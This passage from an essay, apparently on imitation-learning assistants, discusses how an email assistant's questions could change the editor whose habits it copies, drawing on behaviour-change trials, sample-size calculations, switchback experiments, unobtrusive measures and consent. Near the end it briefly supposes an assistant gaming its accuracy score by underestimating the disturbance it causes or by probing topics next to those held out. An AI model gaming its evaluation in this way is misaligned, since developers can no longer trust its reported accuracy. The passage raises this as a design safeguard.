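The invented figures show a ceiling effect, in which the questions have already produced some of the possible improvement. The error can also go the other way, if questions prepare people to respond to a treatment. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) describes a Norwegian study of sex education by Kvalem and colleagues. Among students who had first filled in an 80-item questionnaire, 70% of those who received the training had used a condom the last time they had sex, compared with 51% of those who received no training. Among students who had not filled it in, the figures were 43% with the training and 52% without. The training therefore seemed to help only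 students who had answered the questions. But the groups had between 49 and 148 students, more students had dropped out of some groups than others, and the differences were no longer clear after a year.

That was the clearest interaction in the ten studies the review found. In another study, health education raised attendance at cervical screening by 6 percentage points among women whom researchers had interviewed and by 13 among women they had not interviewed. This looks like a ceiling effect but could easily be chance. The reviewers concluded there were too few good studies to say whether such interactions are common.

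Developers of imitators face this problem whenever they test a change on people they are also questioning. The treatment in a Solomon design can also be a second probe. For example, if developers give editors a questionnaire about their habits before measuring how a month of daily questions affects them, the questionnaire might weaken or strengthen that effect. Using old mail as the baseline avoids this.

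### How many people would it take?

Small effects require large groups. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If each group has n people, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. The true difference, d, needs to be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% limit plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), which gives

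n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* sets out. Applied to the average question-behaviour effects from the earlier reviews, the formula gives these figures:

| Review | Average effect (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 0.24 | about 272 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 0.14 | about 800 |
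| Miles and colleagues | 0.06 | about 4,360 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. Many of the early experiments had only a few dozen, which was far too few to measure effects of the size that later reviews found.

Detecting an interaction takes even more people. An interaction is a difference between two differences, each estimated from half of the sample, so its standard error is twice that of a simple comparison using everyone. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample, and *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* gives the same figure for trials of this type. For an effect of 0.14, a simple trial needs about 1,600 people in total and a Solomon design about 6,400. This sample size is one reason researchers seldom use the design. A large software company could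 recruit that many people, but a small team building an assistant for a publishing house could not.

### Testing a single demonstrator

None of these designs can show what questions do to a particular editor, because she can't be in both the questioned and the unquestioned group. But her assistant's developers could divide her mail into topics, such as extensions, cover designs and late reviewers, and randomly choose which ones the assistant may ask about. If her behaviour changes more on those topics than on the others, the questions are a likely cause.

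Researchers already study phone notifications by repeatedly randomising what each person receives. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* describes a trial that randomly assigned each intern, every week, to notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or to none. In weeks with notifications, interns had a 50% chance of being sent one each day. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a planned trial that will randomly choose one of three types of reminder at every mealtime, partly to see whether people stop responding as the weeks pass. An assistant could randomise its questions in a similar way and measure their effect on the editor's mail over the next few days.

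A large number of messages can make such a test look more powerful than it is. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that experiments which repeatedly switch a treatment on and off can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments. The same is true when whole topics are assigned to probing, because each topic can contain many messages but is assigned only once. With six topics, there are only 20 ways to choose three for probing. Even if the three probed topics changed more than all the others, at least 2 of the 20 choices would produce a difference that large in one direction or the other. The p-value would therefore be at least 10%, and the result could not pass the usual 5% test however many messages she wrote. With eight topics, there are 70 ways to choose four, and the lowest possible p-value falls to 2.9%.

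She also has to write enough messages on each topic. If her mail contained 200 yes-or-no decisions on probed topics and 200 on other topics, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more. With 1,000 of each, it could detect a difference of about 6 points, which is still larger than the average effect of a question. A test on one person can therefore detect a strong reaction, but finding no difference doesn't rule out a weak one.

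Effects may also spill over from one topic to another. If questions about late authors make the editor 10 points more lenient towards them and 6 points more lenient towards late reviewers, a comparison of the two topics will show an effect of only 4 points. If the questions tire her or make her self-conscious about all her mail equally, the comparison will show no effect. Choosing very different topics reduces spillover, but it doesn't prevent a general change in mood or effort. Comparing her mail on every topic with her mail from before the assistant arrived can reveal a general change, though it can't show that the questions caused it.

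Developers could instead choose at random which weeks include questions. In these "switchback" experiments, spillover occurs when the effects of one period carry over into the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) assumes that a treatment's effect fades exponentially. If a question's influence faded this way with a time constant of two weeks, 61% of it would remain after one week and 14% after four. The paper recommends discarding observations from soon after each switch. Otherwise, the error shrinks at best in proportion to the inverse cube root of the experiment's length, so halving it requires an experiment at least eight times as long.

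Discarding data leaves little to work with when there is only one editor. If each block lasts six weeks and the first four are discarded, a year yields only eight complete blocks and about a third of her mail. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) suggests running a series of experiments to find out how long carryover lasts, which would take even longer. If a question changes her permanently, no waiting period will help.

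### Recommendations from medical trials

In the MERIT project, French and colleagues made 14 recommendations for people who run medical trials. They cover how to work out whether reactions to measurement are likely to bias a trial, how to collect more evidence if that is unclear, and how to design the trial to limit the bias. The researchers reviewed earlier studies and polled experts, who then met in October 2018 to discuss the advice. Good evidence shows that some measurements change people, but most of the recommendations rest on expert judgement rather than on trials showing that they work.

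According to the project, the risk is higher when researchers measure people repeatedly, rely on self-reports, show people their results immediately, compare them with a goal, or ask about behaviour that has a well-known social norm. An email assistant could easily meet many of these conditions. If it asked the editor each week how many authors were waiting, then showed her a chart of her progress, it would meet all five. This would also closely resemble a programme designed to make her answer faster, and French and colleagues advise against measurements that overlap with techniques for changing behaviour.

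They also recommend measuring every group in a trial in the same way. If a company compares two assistants and one asks twice as many questions, the extra questions may change how that assistant's users behave. Those users may also be more likely to give up, in which case the company would be scoring the assistant only on people who tolerate being questioned.

French and colleagues say that the bias in a trial is often small enough to ignore, and that precautions should be proportionate to the risk. A Solomon design would be a waste of effort for an assistant that asks the editor three factual questions a year.

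### Measuring without asking

One recommendation is to use records that already exist. The idea goes back to *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), in which Webb, Campbell and colleagues complained that interviews and questionnaires "create as well as measure attitudes", and collected alternatives. At a Chicago museum, staff had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years, so the wear showed how popular the exhibit was. One investigator estimated how much whisky people drank in an officially "dry" town by counting empty bottles in their rubbish.

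Webb and colleagues wanted such measures to supplement interviews, not replace them. Every method has weaknesses, and a conclusion is more convincing when methods with different weaknesses support it. If the editor says she is patient with new authors and her old mail shows the same, the assistant has better evidence than either source alone would provide.

*Unobtrusive measures for media research* (Araujo and Neijens, 2021) describes the digital versions, such as browsing logs and data that people download and donate to researchers. These records can also mislead. Some events are never recorded, and some records don't survive. The editor may settle her hardest cases by telephone and delete her angriest letters, and a colleague may sometimes write from her account. People also present themselves carefully to an audience even when no researcher is involved.

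### Rules for an imitator that asks questions

The assistant should observe before it asks. In the earlier example, it needed six questions to find the editor's limit on extensions among 64 possibilities. If her old mail narrows these to eight, three questions are enough. The main drawback is that reading her mail reduces her privacy. Old mail may also be out of date or contain no example of a rare case.

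When the assistant does ask, a fixed or random order makes the effects of earlier questions easier to detect. Pew Research Center randomises the order of many lists, but notes that this spreads the bias evenly rather than removing it. For a single editor, random order at least keeps the assistant from always asking about exceptions just after strictness. The measure that other questions most easily disturb should come first. French and Sutton cite a study in which women with breast cancer reported more anxiety when the anxiety questions came at the end of a questionnaire about their illness and support than when they came at the beginning.

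With a fixed order, the assistant can't adapt its questions to earlier answers. This did not measurably worsen the results of Deng and colleagues' interviews, but it can greatly increase the number of questions needed to learn something narrow. Finding the editor's limit takes six adaptive questions, whereas a fixed list would need up to 63, one for each boundary between neighbouring values. As a compromise, the assistant could choose questions in small batches and shuffle each batch.

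Neutral wording limits what a question can suggest. Pew Research Center recommends offering a choice between two statements instead of asking whether people agree with one, since some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. It also puts open questions before closed ones on the same subject. After the 2008 US election, 58% of voters chose the economy from a list as the issue that had mattered most to them, but only 35% named it when they had no list. French and Sutton add that people who would otherwise make up an answer will often choose "don't know" if it is available. An assistant that offers this option will get fewer answers, but fewer of them will be made up. Split ballots provide strong evidence that wording matters, but Fowler's results suggest that developers can't reliably tell whether a question is neutral by reading it. Developers also can't test every question that a language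 model writes during a conversation.

Limiting the number of questions and spacing them out should reduce fatigue. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* advises offering more demanding activities less often, with an hour-long one perhaps every two or three days and a two-minute one a few times a day. The survey experiments in Liberia and Malawi support limits on long sessions, but they don't show how far apart short questions should be. The assistant learns more slowly with fewer questions, and spacing them out won't undo a lasting change in the person. A question that comes every Friday may also act as a reminder, so irregular timing could be better.

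A developer could also charge the assistant for the disturbance it expects to cause. Instead of choosing the question with the highest expected information gain, it would choose the one with the highest value of

EIG(q) − λ × D(q)

where D(q) is the expected size of the change in the editor's behaviour, in percentage points, and λ is the price per point. Suppose a direct question about second extensions provides 0.53 bits and shifts her behaviour by 4 points, while forwarding a real request provides 0.30 bits and shifts it by half a point. At a price of 0.1 bits per point, the direct question is worth 0.13 and the forwarded request 0.25, so the assistant forwards the request. If no question has a value above zero, it asks nothing.

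D has to count changes in both directions as positive, so that opposite changes in different editors don't cancel out. The estimate of D should also come from trials with other people, because an assistant rewarded for its own accuracy could gain by underestimating the harm. Such trials may need thousands of participants and would give only an average for each type of question. There is no direct evidence yet that such a penalty works, and setting its size requires a judgement about how much accuracy is worth.

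Finally, developers should score the assistant on behaviour that its probes did not target. The safest test uses mail that the editor sent before the first probe. A score based on those replies can't reward the assistant for changing her, so this rule needs less experimental support than the others. However, a test on old mail will wrongly penalise the assistant for learning about changes that the editor made for her own reasons. Mail on topics randomly excluded from probing is more recent, but probes on other topics can still affect it, and an assistant rewarded for its accuracy on the excluded topics might gain by asking about closely related ones. Both tests require developers to withhold some data from training.

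### Should the demonstrator know?

A demonstrator's behaviour would change least if she didn't know that anyone was copying her. People rejected unfair offers more often when they knew that an AI system would learn from their choices, so telling the editor about the assistant may change the behaviour it learns. But reading her mail without telling her would deny her any say over how her letters are used.

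Medical researchers face the same conflict. French and colleagues cite evidence that people who could read their step counter became more active, while people who wore a sealed one, which researchers had told them was a "posture monitor", did not. French and colleagues accept that withholding information can sometimes be justified, but only if the research has strong scientific merit and a plan for dealing with any harm. They say researchers must also justify the withholding in their plans and to an ethics committee, withhold as little as possible, and disclose what they withheld as soon as they can. McCambridge and colleagues, who kept the students in AMADEUS-1 from knowing that they were in a trial, have defended deception in some studies of this kind.

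An email assistant would have trouble meeting these conditions, because it reads private emails over a long period and its developers can get much of what they need honestly by asking the editor's permission to use emails she has already sent. Learning about the assistant now can't change what she wrote last year. But she may remove embarrassing emails before she agrees, which would make the record less complete, and the authors who wrote to her have not consented.

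For new mail, she could agree in advance to let the assistant learn from randomly chosen weeks without telling her which ones. She would then be unable to change her behavior just for those weeks, though she might write more carefully in all of them. She could also agree to receive an occasional invented request. This would avoid deceiving her about the practice in general, but she might begin to suspect that real authors' requests were tests and answer them differently.

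Telling a demonstrator more about how the assistant learns from her might sometimes reduce its effect on her behavior. French and colleagues advise researchers to consider how participants may use measurement for their own purposes. An editor who wants a kinder assistant may write kinder letters to teach it. She would have less reason to change her letters if she could tell the assistant how she wanted it to behave and knew that it would keep those instructions separate from its record of her habits.
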